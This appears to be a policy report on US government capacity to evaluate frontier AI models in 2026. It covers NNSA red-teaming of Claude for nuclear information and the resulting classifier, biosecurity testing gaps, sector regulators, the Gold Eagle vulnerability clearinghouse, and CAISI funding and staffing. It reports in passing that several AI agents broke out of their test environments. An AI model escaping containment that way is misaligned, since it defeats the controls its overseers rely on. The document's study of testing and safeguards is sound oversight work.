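For nuclear weapons, the government found a way to use its secret knowledge to test a company's model. In April 2024, the NNSA began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

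The arrangement worked because the NNSA's experts knew which details would help someone build a bomb, and could ask about them without the questions leaving a classified system. Anthropic's staff did not know which details these were, and most could not legally have found out. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says that after a year of red-teaming, the company and the NNSA began to develop safeguards together.

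The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear matters might be dangerous. Experts can use such a list to share their judgement without revealing the secrets behind it. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. It then wrote more than 300 artificial prompts to test the classifier without reading customers' chats, and the agency checked whether the classifications were right (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*).

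*Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 2025) reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in testing and that Anthropic had begun using it on some of Claude's traffic by August 2025. How well it works in real use depends on the mistakes it makes. If one conversation in a million were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would raise about a thousand false alarms for each real threat. Anthropic said the tool was performing well on real conversations but could flag innocent ones.

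The project's public results are about a safeguard. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has disclosed how much information about weapons design Claude could provide, so outsiders can't tell how much risk there was without the safeguard.

Copying the arrangement in biology would be difficult. One department controls the secret information about nuclear weapons, and a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can track. Much of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons is published in scientific journals, and the rest is spread over several agencies. The materials and equipment are routinely used in medicine and research. A classifier would have to distinguish a few dangerous conversations from the many in which students, doctors and vaccine researchers ask about the same organisms.

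### Which federal instructions cover biology?

The Federal Register text of the June 2026 order limits the classified benchmark to "advanced cyber capabilities" and provides for no equivalent in biology or chemistry. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list this omission among the gaps in federal oversight.

For the largest general-purpose models, the gap may be narrower in practice. A model that is exceptionally good at hacking is likely to be good at biology too, and once officials have access to it, they could test both if the company agrees. The Center can also test for biological and chemical risks under its own voluntary agreements. The gap is wider for models built for biology. In May 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that it offers only to approved users. Such a model could greatly help a biologist and still fall well below a threshold based on hacking ability.

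Leaving biology out was probably easier than including it. Officials had just seen what Mythos could do to software, and they could use automatically scored hacking tests. A biology threshold would have to rely on exams and proxy tasks whose relation to the real danger is uncertain. That uncertainty is a reason to set a cautious threshold backed by expert judgement, not to omit one.

Since the White House used NSPM-11 to cancel Biden's testing instructions, the clearest public instructions on biology and chemistry have been the Center's mandate and the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recommends that the government evaluate frontier models for risks including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also recommends that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check both the order and the customer, and that the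 government enforce this. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that the plan's priorities had not yet become new policies.

Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed in May 2025, governs biological research, not AI models. It stopped federal funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous and told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to replace the existing rules on risky research and DNA orders. It also called for a strategy on research that isn't federally funded. According to the Belfer report, the office had published neither the revised research policy nor the strategy by August 2026. These rules are relevant to AI because someone with a model's instructions still needs materials and somewhere to work.

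Later documents have added little about testing. The White House's proposed legislative framework of March 2026 contained no safeguards for biological risks. Six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes biosecurity among the risks they should control, but Panjabi (2026) observed in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that it leaves them largely free to decide how and when to act. Several bills in Congress would require assessments of AI's role in biological threats or compulsory checks on DNA orders, but none had passed by August.

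### Specialised tools and other gaps

The Belfer report describes the evaluation of biological risk as "a lagging rather than a leading indicator". Part of the problem is that developers decide whether a model has crossed their own danger thresholds, and no government body verifies the decision. For example, when Anthropic made a close judgement about whether a model had crossed its threshold for novel weapons, it disclosed its doubts, but nobody outside the company had to agree with its conclusion before the release.

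Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to give the Center power to require biological tests before release. Testers would examine whether a model can produce working protocols, help non-experts past practical problems, make a pathogen more harmful or help someone get round existing controls. They also want other evaluators to be able to reproduce the tests. This is the hardest condition to meet, because a test with public questions soon stops being useful and only people with clearance can repeat one based on secret knowledge.

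The proposed powers would also cover smaller models that specialise in biology. These include design tools, which can suggest new proteins or predict their structure. University researchers build many of these tools and publish them for anyone to download. The research group Epoch AI reviewed about 370 such models and found that fewer than 3% of the accompanying papers described any safeguards. The Center's agreements for testing unreleased models are with companies that build general-purpose ones, so they don't cover most of these tools. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the Center lead tests of the most advanced design tools with help from TRAINS.

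Testing each kind of model separately could miss what they can do together. A beginner would struggle to operate a design tool, but an AI agent might operate it for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may create risks that neither technology presents to the same degree alone. To test the combination, an evaluator would have to give the agent access to such tools, much as AISI gives models hacking software.

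Screening DNA orders cannot fully make up for the lack of dependable safeguards on open-weight models. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) notes that AI-designed genetic sequences can evade traditional screening.

### How near is the danger?

Bill Gates warned in September 2026 that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including one for biological attacks. Anthropic has disclosed five cases of people misusing its models in biology and has banned the accounts. One case involved a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Panjabi, the White House's senior biosecurity official under Biden, agrees with Gates that AI crossed a threshold, but says it did so at the design stage. An attacker still needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and in his view "AI has not yet dissolved those barriers".

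The Hong trial partly supports him, since about 95% of the people with AI failed to complete the central tasks. But it also shows that some laboratory skills are harder for beginners than others. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a teacher. Most people failed at assembling DNA and producing the virus. The AI group struggled with assembling DNA partly because the models gave them wrong information.

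Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe hands-on skill as a significant but shrinking barrier. Automated laboratories can do some of the work that used to require manual skill, and commercial ones will run experiments for customers. If the barrier is shrinking, a trial in which beginners do everything themselves will increasingly understate the risk.

Both sides accept that models can now give real help with planning, and that turning a plan into a weapon remains difficult. They disagree about how long it will stay difficult, which an exam cannot show. Panjabi suggests watching for specific events, such as a person without advanced training using AI to solve an experimental problem that used to need an expert, and deciding beforehand how the government will respond. He wants independent evaluators to look for such events before a model's release, so that officials don't have to rely on what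 companies choose to disclose.

Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models would provide some of this evidence. It would need more than 600 beginners, about four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the same low starting point. Counting how many steps each person completes, instead of only who finishes, would give a clearer answer with fewer people. Participants in either version would need weeks in a laboratory, so the government could not fit the trial into a 30-day review. It would have to run trials regularly and use the results to interpret the quicker tests it gives to each new model.

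## Can the agencies responsible for banks, power and health judge advanced AI?

Some sector agencies can judge AI products, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, does so routinely. They are much less able to assess how much new models increase the danger to banks, power grids or hospitals. Most of them depend on the Center and the NSA to learn what the models themselves can do.

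### Three kinds of assessment

"Assessing AI" can mean three jobs. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads patients' notes and suggests who should see a doctor first. A small company built the program on another company's frontier model.

A model assessment measures what the underlying model can do in general, such as answer medical questions or find software flaws. The result is the same whether a hospital or a bank uses the model, so a central tester can run the assessment once for everybody.

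A product assessment covers the finished program, including the small company's instructions for the model, the connection to the hospital's records and what the nurses see on their screens. Judging the program requires real notes from patients whose outcomes are known, and a limit on how many emergencies it may miss. A good score on a medical exam doesn't show how many it would miss or how many are too many. The sector's own regulator has to set the limit and check the evidence, although the company can run the tests.

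A sector risk assessment deals with what other people's use of AI could do to an industry. Criminals using AI can disable a hospital's computers even if the hospital has never bought an AI product. If a central tester finds that a new model can break into a common type of industrial controller, the sector agency still has to work out with operators how many power companies use that controller, whether attackers can reach it from the internet, and whether engineers could run the plant by hand while the controller is being fixed.

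### Do sector agencies need their own model testers?

There is a good argument that these agencies don't each need their own testing team. A model's skill at finding flaws does not change from one industry to the next. Nine federal departments and agencies lead on critical infrastructure. If each had its own team, the teams would compete for the same few specialists and ask companies for the same unreleased models, and each extra copy of a model would give thieves another chance to steal it.

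The main objection is that a general test may not resemble the equipment an industry uses. On AISI's industrial range, for example, the first Mythos never got past the office computers. An engineer from a power company could say whether real plants separate office and industrial systems in the same way. The agency also needs somebody who understands that three successes in ten attempts give a very uncertain estimate of the success rate.

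These are reasons to have a few people who can help write realistic tasks and read the results critically, which they could do through TRAINS. These reasons don't justify a separate model-testing laboratory in each department, except in the Energy Department, because it controls the secret information that nuclear tests require.

### What auditors found in the sector assessments

The best evidence on sector risk assessments comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviews 17 of the assessments that Biden ordered in 2023 and agencies submitted in early 2024. They cover the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and one subsector. None fully met all six criteria that GAO drew from federal guidance.

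| What the assessment should do | Fully met, out of 17 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Explain its method | 15 | Two were incomplete; one of these did not name its sources |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identify risks, including threats, weaknesses, likelihood and impact | 0 | All but one left out likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | No measure combined likelihood with harm |
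| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One did not address this |
| Match those remedies to particular risks | 0 | Seven did so in part and ten not at all |

The missing likelihoods matter most, because an agency that lists a citywide blackout and a faulty billing program as risks can't tell which to spend money on first without estimating how probable each is. In one assessment, an agency wrote that multiple strategies existed for keeping networks reliable but did not name them.

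Much of the fault lay with DHS, because most agencies had followed its template, which left out likelihood, the level of risk and any link between remedies and risks. The agencies also had only 90 days and little data on past incidents. An agency could have met every criterion in the GAO review with a badly wrong estimate, because GAO checked only whether the assessments were complete. GAO also withheld the names of the agencies and sectors behind each finding because the information might be sensitive, so outsiders can't tell whether the Treasury, HHS or the Energy Department did better than the others.

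DHS sorted the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI failures caused by poor design or installation. Attacks on AI systems and AI failures mostly involve products that an industry has chosen to use. Models such as Mythos have increased concern about attacks that use AI, and an agency cannot estimate that risk without knowing what current models can do.

DHS improved its template in August 2024, agreed to fill the remaining gaps and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025. Trump rescinded Biden's order before the second round was due. In March 2025 he ordered a review of federal infrastructure policy, and DHS says agencies cannot develop any sector risk assessments until part of that review is complete. In July 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027, two years later than DHS first planned.

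The only round that agencies are known to have finished therefore predates Mythos by more than two years. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* has since concluded that advances in AI will probably favour attackers in the near term by reducing the time and expertise an attack requires. It does not show how large this effect will be in each sector agency's own industry.

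### Treasury and the banks

The Treasury leads on financial-sector security but supervises few firms itself. One of its bureaus, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and other independent regulators cover most of the rest. Bank examiners can ask a bank to show how it tested a model it uses for lending, and they can examine some of the technology companies that serve it. But examiners have no general power to make a developer change a frontier model.

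Bank examiners have long experience with statistical models, such as those that predict whether a borrower will repay. A bank can check these predictions against later defaults. A frontier model might both answer customers and write payment software, so a bank's past records cover much less of what the model could do.

The Treasury's published work is mostly about how financial firms use AI. In a March 2024 report based on interviews with people at 42 financial and technology companies, its staff warned of a growing gap between large and small institutions. In February 2026 the department released a shared vocabulary and a voluntary risk framework for the industry. Both documents can help a bank assess a product, but neither measures how much a model like Mythos adds to the risk of an attack on the payment system. The Treasury may know more than it has published, since it helped design the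 classified hacking benchmark.

### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the June 2026 order gave the Treasury the more technical job of forming a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI tools had produced a large number of flaw reports, many of them duplicates or mistakes, and different organisations were scanning the same programs. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in mid-July, nearly two weeks after the deadline, and said it was already receiving reports and prioritising them.

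Reports enter through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CISA already used it as its main tool for disclosing flaws, according to the law-firm note *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (Mondaq). Software on the platform removes duplicates and ranks the reports. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then report a flaw to the company or volunteers who maintain the affected program, so they can patch it before attackers learn of it. Gold Eagle is also meant to get validated information and patches to the people who run the affected systems. It coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out.

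It is less clear who runs Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it inside the Treasury, with support from other departments, while Mondaq lists the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations.

A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that security specialists doubted the clearinghouse's leadership and size. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, said the Treasury had neither the mission nor the working relationships for the job. She also warned that the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos of Corridor saw no need for the government to step in, and pointed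 out that Congress had already given CISA the job of spreading awareness of flaws. He would instead restaff CISA and rebuild its partnerships.

Some of these critics have a commercial interest. Dan Lorenc, for example, expects few people to report a flaw to the clearinghouse first, and his company, Chainguard, has launched its own coordination project. But Lorenc also thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Officials know which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting, so they can tell a power company which patch to install first. Speed matters because patches arrived an average of seven days after working exploits, according to figures the security firm Mandiant gave in March 2026.

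The Treasury's inexperience probably matters little for checking individual reports, because Carnegie Mellon and CISA do much of that work. It matters more when officials decide which flaws deserve national attention or ask Congress to fund the programme.

Companies also have to trust the clearinghouse with unrepaired flaws. Moussouris called such a collection a "juicy target". In November the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, took some of its systems offline after a breach (Arghire, 2026, *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*). No published account connects the breach with Gold Eagle, whose reports go through Carnegie Mellon, but the breach may still make companies more cautious about sharing secrets with a Treasury programme.

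Gold Eagle takes in reports, but its effect on the speed of repairs is unknown. The White House gave no figures for flaws reported or repaired when it launched the programme. Moussouris advised the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

### Health: strong powers over products

The FDA has the clearest power to judge AI of any agency in these three sectors. Companies generally need its authorisation before they can sell software for diagnosing or treating disease, unless the risk is low. By January 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Many do one narrow task, such as looking for signs of a stroke in a scan, and reviewers can compare the software's answers with confirmed diagnoses.

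In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the data they used for training and testing, report how well the device works for different groups of patients, and explain how they will watch for problems after the sale. This is a full product assessment because the reviewers judge the device in its intended use.

The method fits less well when a device depends on another company's frontier model. The FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, so that each change does not need a new application. To write such a plan, the manufacturer has to know what will change and how to test it. A small company that rents its model from a large developer may learn about an update only when it arrives.

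The FDA's powers also have limits. Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can review the basis for the advice. A chatbot sold for general use is not normally a medical device either, even if many users ask about their symptoms. A model can therefore influence a great deal of medical care without FDA review.

The FDA's device reviewers include physicians, engineers and statisticians, which makes them better suited to judging advanced AI than the staff of most sector agencies. In March 2025 HHS announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said it would spare the reviewers. HHS would need more than expertise in whether devices are safe for patients to judge how easily a new model could break into a hospital's computer systems.

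HHS relies mainly on general security rules to address that danger. Hospitals and insurers must protect patients' electronic records, and so must any AI company that handles those records for them. Makers of internet-connected medical devices must have a plan for finding and repairing flaws, which becomes more important as models get better at finding them. HHS can enforce these rules without testing a model, but it can't judge whether a manufacturer plans to repair flaws quickly enough unless it knows what current models can do.

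### Energy: the best laboratories and limited powers

The Energy Department has the strongest technical staff of the three, but much of its known work on frontier models concerns nuclear weapons. The NNSA's tests of Claude do not show whether a model could shut down a power station. Other national laboratories study the grid. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to TRAINS, has long worked on power systems and could help the Center build more realistic tests.

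In April 2024 the department published a summary of its first assessment of AI in energy, which it prepared with help from Lawrence Livermore. The assessment covered AI systems that fail by accident, attacks on AI systems, attackers who use AI, and tampering with AI software before it reaches an operator. It gave the industry a useful list of dangers, but models have since become so much better at hacking that it is a poor guide to the current risk.

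The department has few powers over the software a utility uses. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent regulator, approves compulsory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. A non-profit body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the standards and can fine companies that break them. State regulators oversee most of the local networks that carry power to homes.

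The federal standards include rules on who can log in to control systems and how operators handle patches. They apply whether or not an attacker uses AI, which is mostly an advantage because a locked account or a repaired flaw stops intruders either way. Operators do not have to assess frontier models to comply. But if a model lets attackers exploit a flaw within minutes of its discovery, regulators may have to shorten deadlines they set for slower human attackers. They would need results from the Center or the NSA to know by how much.

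The June 2026 order gives no task to the Energy Department or FERC. It mentions local utilities only as operators that CISA should help. Although the Energy Department has the laboratories, the order gives it no role in telling these utilities what the newest models can do.

### CISA and the smallest operators

Section 2(c) of the June 2026 order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal networks and to set up or expand programmes that strengthen AI-based defensive tools. The guidance also had to make security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", easier to get for other agencies, states and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals and community banks.

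Later in June, CISA issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that gives federal civilian agencies as little as three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), a post on Bureaucracy Times, a blog about the federal government. But CISA cannot impose such a deadline on a private hospital or bank.

There is much less evidence that small operators have access to frontier models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but no comparable information is public about community banks or rural hospitals. The identities of the trusted partners who get models early under the August framework are also unknown. Whether CISA itself has access is unclear. The White House said Gold Eagle would use frontier AI but did not name a model or say which agencies' staff could use it.

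Access alone would do little for a small operator. A rural hospital that learned of 50 flaws in its equipment would need someone to confirm them and would have to wait for the manufacturers to repair most of them. The hospital would probably gain more from having CISA or a contractor run the scans and help with the repairs. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not make clear how the government would fund expanded services for states and local authorities.

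CISA was also in a weak position to reach these operators. In April 2026, two months before the order gave the agency more to do, Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* described its work with industry as stalled. The White House official whom CISA had to consult has also changed: in November Kirsten Davies, formerly Unilever's head of cybersecurity, replaced Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*.

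House Republicans have proposed some remedies. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* lists four bills. One would create a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA. Another would set up a board there to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI, and suggest ways to prevent more of them. The sponsors introduced the bills late in the year and will have to reintroduce them if Congress does not pass them before the next Congress meets on 3 January.

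### Reporting attacks

Reports of real attacks could supply the likelihoods missing from the sector assessments. But companies have reasons not to report attacks or flaws, since doing so may lead to lawsuits or questions from regulators. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could face both if it disclosed flaws to Gold Eagle. The House bill for an investigations board addresses the same fear by ruling out civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings.

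Members of the White House's AI task force met on 12 November 2026 and discussed how infrastructure companies could disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reported. Emil Michael, the vice chair, also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. OpenAI and other developers had disclosed several cases of AI agents breaking out of their test environments, often weeks or months after they happened. The administration's account of the meeting did not mention any decision.

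An agency would need reports from both developers and victims to estimate how often AI contributes to attacks on a sector. A hospital can see that somebody has encrypted its files, but usually can't tell whether the attacker used a model. The developer may have a record of the attacker's requests without knowing which hospital was attacked. Even with both kinds of report, the agency would miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

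Companies that share information about threats under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already get protection from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and public disclosure. The law lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again for a few days from 31 January 2026, Bureaucracy Times reported. A stopgap funding bill in September extended it to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

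Thirty-five industry groups, including banks and utilities, have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035. The House put such an extension in its version of the annual defence bill. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long renewal also bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people say.

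How much harm another lapse would do is uncertain. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group for sharing such information, has seen little change in sharing while the law has lacked a long-term renewal. But the longest lapse so far lasted six weeks, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the law. They might behave differently if they thought the protection had ended permanently.

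A 2022 law will also require many infrastructure companies to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24. The requirement does not apply until CISA issues its final rule, which was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027 and exempt most small businesses. CISA would then receive the fewest reports from small operators, which it probably already knows least about.

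By early December Congress had not decided the future of the 2015 law. The defence bill was at risk of failing for the first time in decades because of disputes over the Iran war and military spending, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026), and negotiators were considering attaching it to another stopgap funding bill. On 4 December The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) described talks on funding the government into late March. Such a stopgap could also extend the law, as September's did, but negotiators had not reached a deal, and the law's protections were due to expire a week later.

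## Do the testing bodies have enough experts, and how could they get more?

The Center has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington but too few for its duties, and none of its teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. Other agencies have lost people whose knowledge the testers need, particularly in biosecurity and cyber defence. Officials have several ways to bring in more experts, but the quickest tend to supply only a few people for a short time.

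### The skills one evaluation needs

The Center would need several kinds of expertise to find out whether a new model could break into a power company's network.

| Requirement | Work on this evaluation | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Build the software that lets the model use hacking tools, and try several designs | The model struggles with the software and looks less capable than it is |
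| Knowledge of the threat | Design a realistic network and read the records of each attack | The model passes or fails for reasons that wouldn't matter in a real attack |
| Statistics | Decide how many runs to make and how certain the score is | Officials mistake a lucky result for a reliable one |
| Secure computing | Keep the model off the real internet, and keep thieves away from the model | The model attacks a real target, or somebody steals it |
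| Security clearance | Compare the tasks with what the government secretly knows about foreign hackers | Testers measure skills that real attackers don't need |

For a biological test, a virologist would replace the hacking specialist, but much of the other work would stay the same. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that this work takes a lot of labour even when a computer does the scoring, because evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning.

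Few people combine these skills because they belong to separate careers. A virologist can work for decades without building software for an AI agent, and an engineer at an AI company has rarely needed a security clearance. The Center therefore has to assemble teams. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. It describes the teams as small, so a single resignation can remove most of a team's knowledge of a subject.

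The Center's employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Citizenship makes it easier to get a security clearance, but the rule excludes many researchers at AI companies, which recruit from all over the world. The San Francisco office allows engineers at nearby AI companies to join the Center without moving.

### Money and headcount

Congress gave the Center $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan of another $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies upgrade their technology, was spread over 2025 and 2026, bringing the 2026 total to about $15 million.

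Published comparisons with Britain differ because not all of them count the loan. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million from Congress and put the Center's budget at about one-eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer included the loan and reported that AISI has "almost six times" the Center's funding. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

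The Center's headcount is harder to establish. Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff as the Center. Britain's technology department, DSIT, says AISI has over 100 technical staff, while The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its total at roughly 100 employees. If the total is near 100, the Center has at most about 33 people. It could have more if the figure of 100 leaves out AISI's policy and operations staff. The Associated Press reported departures from the Center but did not say how many.

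A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If each employee costs $250,000 to $350,000 a year, including benefits and support, $10 million pays for about 29 to 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The $350,000 figure comes from the Institute for Progress, which multiplied the highest ordinary federal salary in Washington, $195,200, by 1.8.

The Institute for Progress also adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then adds 10% of that new total for contracts and 8% of it for computing. At those rates, $10 million would pay for 22 to 31 people and about $680,000 of computing. Excluding support staff, the Center would have about 19 to 28 specialists, or three to five for each team.

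The computing budget is small. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A test made up of a hundred full-length runs on AISI's main practice network would use 10 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that test would cost $50,000, and the whole computing budget would pay for about thirteen of them. The cost would be lower if developers gave the Center free access.

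The next table applies the same assumptions to the budgets that officials and outside experts have proposed. The staff numbers are illustrations, not official plans.

| Yearly budget | Origin of the figure | Staff at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, with half of the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | A House bill to make the Center permanent | 44 |
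| $27 million | Trump's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress, to carry out all of the Center's tasks under the AI Action Plan | 185 |
| $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte, the House bill's sponsor | 220 |

The plan gives the Center seventeen tasks. According to the Institute for Progress, $26 million would cover basic evaluations and standards but leave many secondary tasks unfunded. Trump's budget request is close to that figure, though his officials prepared it before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

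The estimate of $84 million may be too low. The Institute for Progress assumed that a good set of tests could run for many years without major updates, so the staff who built the tests could move on to running them. Hacking tests have become outdated much faster, as AISI's expert-level tasks did within about a year. But the estimate also uses a top federal salary for everybody, which overstates the cost of administrators.

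The Institute for Progress also calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain. That figure is a poor guide to what the Center needs, because it costs about as much to test a model in a large country as in a small one.

Some members of both parties support more money for the Center. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July that it could "certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte, a Republican, thinks it will eventually need close to $100 million a year, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have backed an amendment for that amount. Obernolte withdrew the amendment, and news reports give two reasons, which may both be true. FedScoop reported that nobody yet knew how much the Center would need, and Transformer cited a House rule that kept the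 bill below a ceiling of $20 million.

The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October, but the government was still running on temporary funding in early December. Such funding usually keeps agencies near the previous year's level. Since the loan covered only 2025 and 2026, the Center may have had less to spend in autumn 2026 than in the summer.

The Commerce Department could increase the Center's budget without waiting for Congress. NIST has about $1.1 billion a year for its laboratories' core work, and the Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders can move around 70% of this between projects. Raising the Center's budget from $10 million to $27 million would take about 2% of that flexible money. However, this would leave less for other NIST research, and the administration has also proposed cutting NIST's budget for 2027.

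### Three heads in four months

The Center changed leaders repeatedly during 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the Center, but he was gone within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still in onboarding, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a harsher account from the Washington Post, in which officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

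Chris Fall replaced him. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). This was strong experience for managing federal research, but less directly relevant to testing AI models than Burns's. Fall resigned in July after three months.

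Axios quoted a Commerce official as saying that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman took over as acting director of the Center. He was a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and had become director of NIST only on 30 June. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but had not done so by early December, so Raman had to run the Center alongside the rest of NIST.

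It is hard to tell how much damage this did. Transformer reported in July that testing and research were continuing as before. The Center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to act as people intend). Even so, a specialist considering a job there could not know who the next director would be or what priorities they would set. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to transfer three senior officials from the Center, a large share of the leaders of such a small organisation.

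### Losses in biosecurity, NIST and CISA

The White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of Biden's term. They coordinated the many agencies that deal with dangerous organisms and advised senior officials on science. The team shrank rapidly after Trump returned, and at times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity. These figures come from a Washington Post report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). The report relied mainly on anonymous former officials, several of whom had worked for both presidents.

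The people who took over the work at different times included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little knowledge of the field, and an Air Force doctor. Without a clearance, the fellow could not have read the most important intelligence on biological weapons.

Units in other parts of the government closed or broke up too. The White House removed all the staff of its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. The National Security Council shut its health security unit, and reorganisations split up groups working on biological threats in DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of Lawrence Livermore, independently noted in an April workshop report that several national biosecurity institutions had stood down,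 including the central coordinating function at the White House.

A White House official did not answer the newspaper's questions about staffing, but said that the administration's commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing", and that Biden's policy had been inadequate and technically limited despite the number of people working on it. A large team doesn't guarantee good policy, but the administration's replacement for the rules on screening DNA orders was a year overdue in August 2026, and the lack of staff may be one reason.

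Few, if any, of the people who left the White House would have tested models themselves. The Center could still test whether a model can plan an experiment, but fewer officials can now judge how serious the result is and get several departments to respond. The White House has begun to rebuild some of this capacity. By August, OpenAI had briefed it and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House's cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official. Agencies that rely on company briefings still need their own experts to question what they are told.

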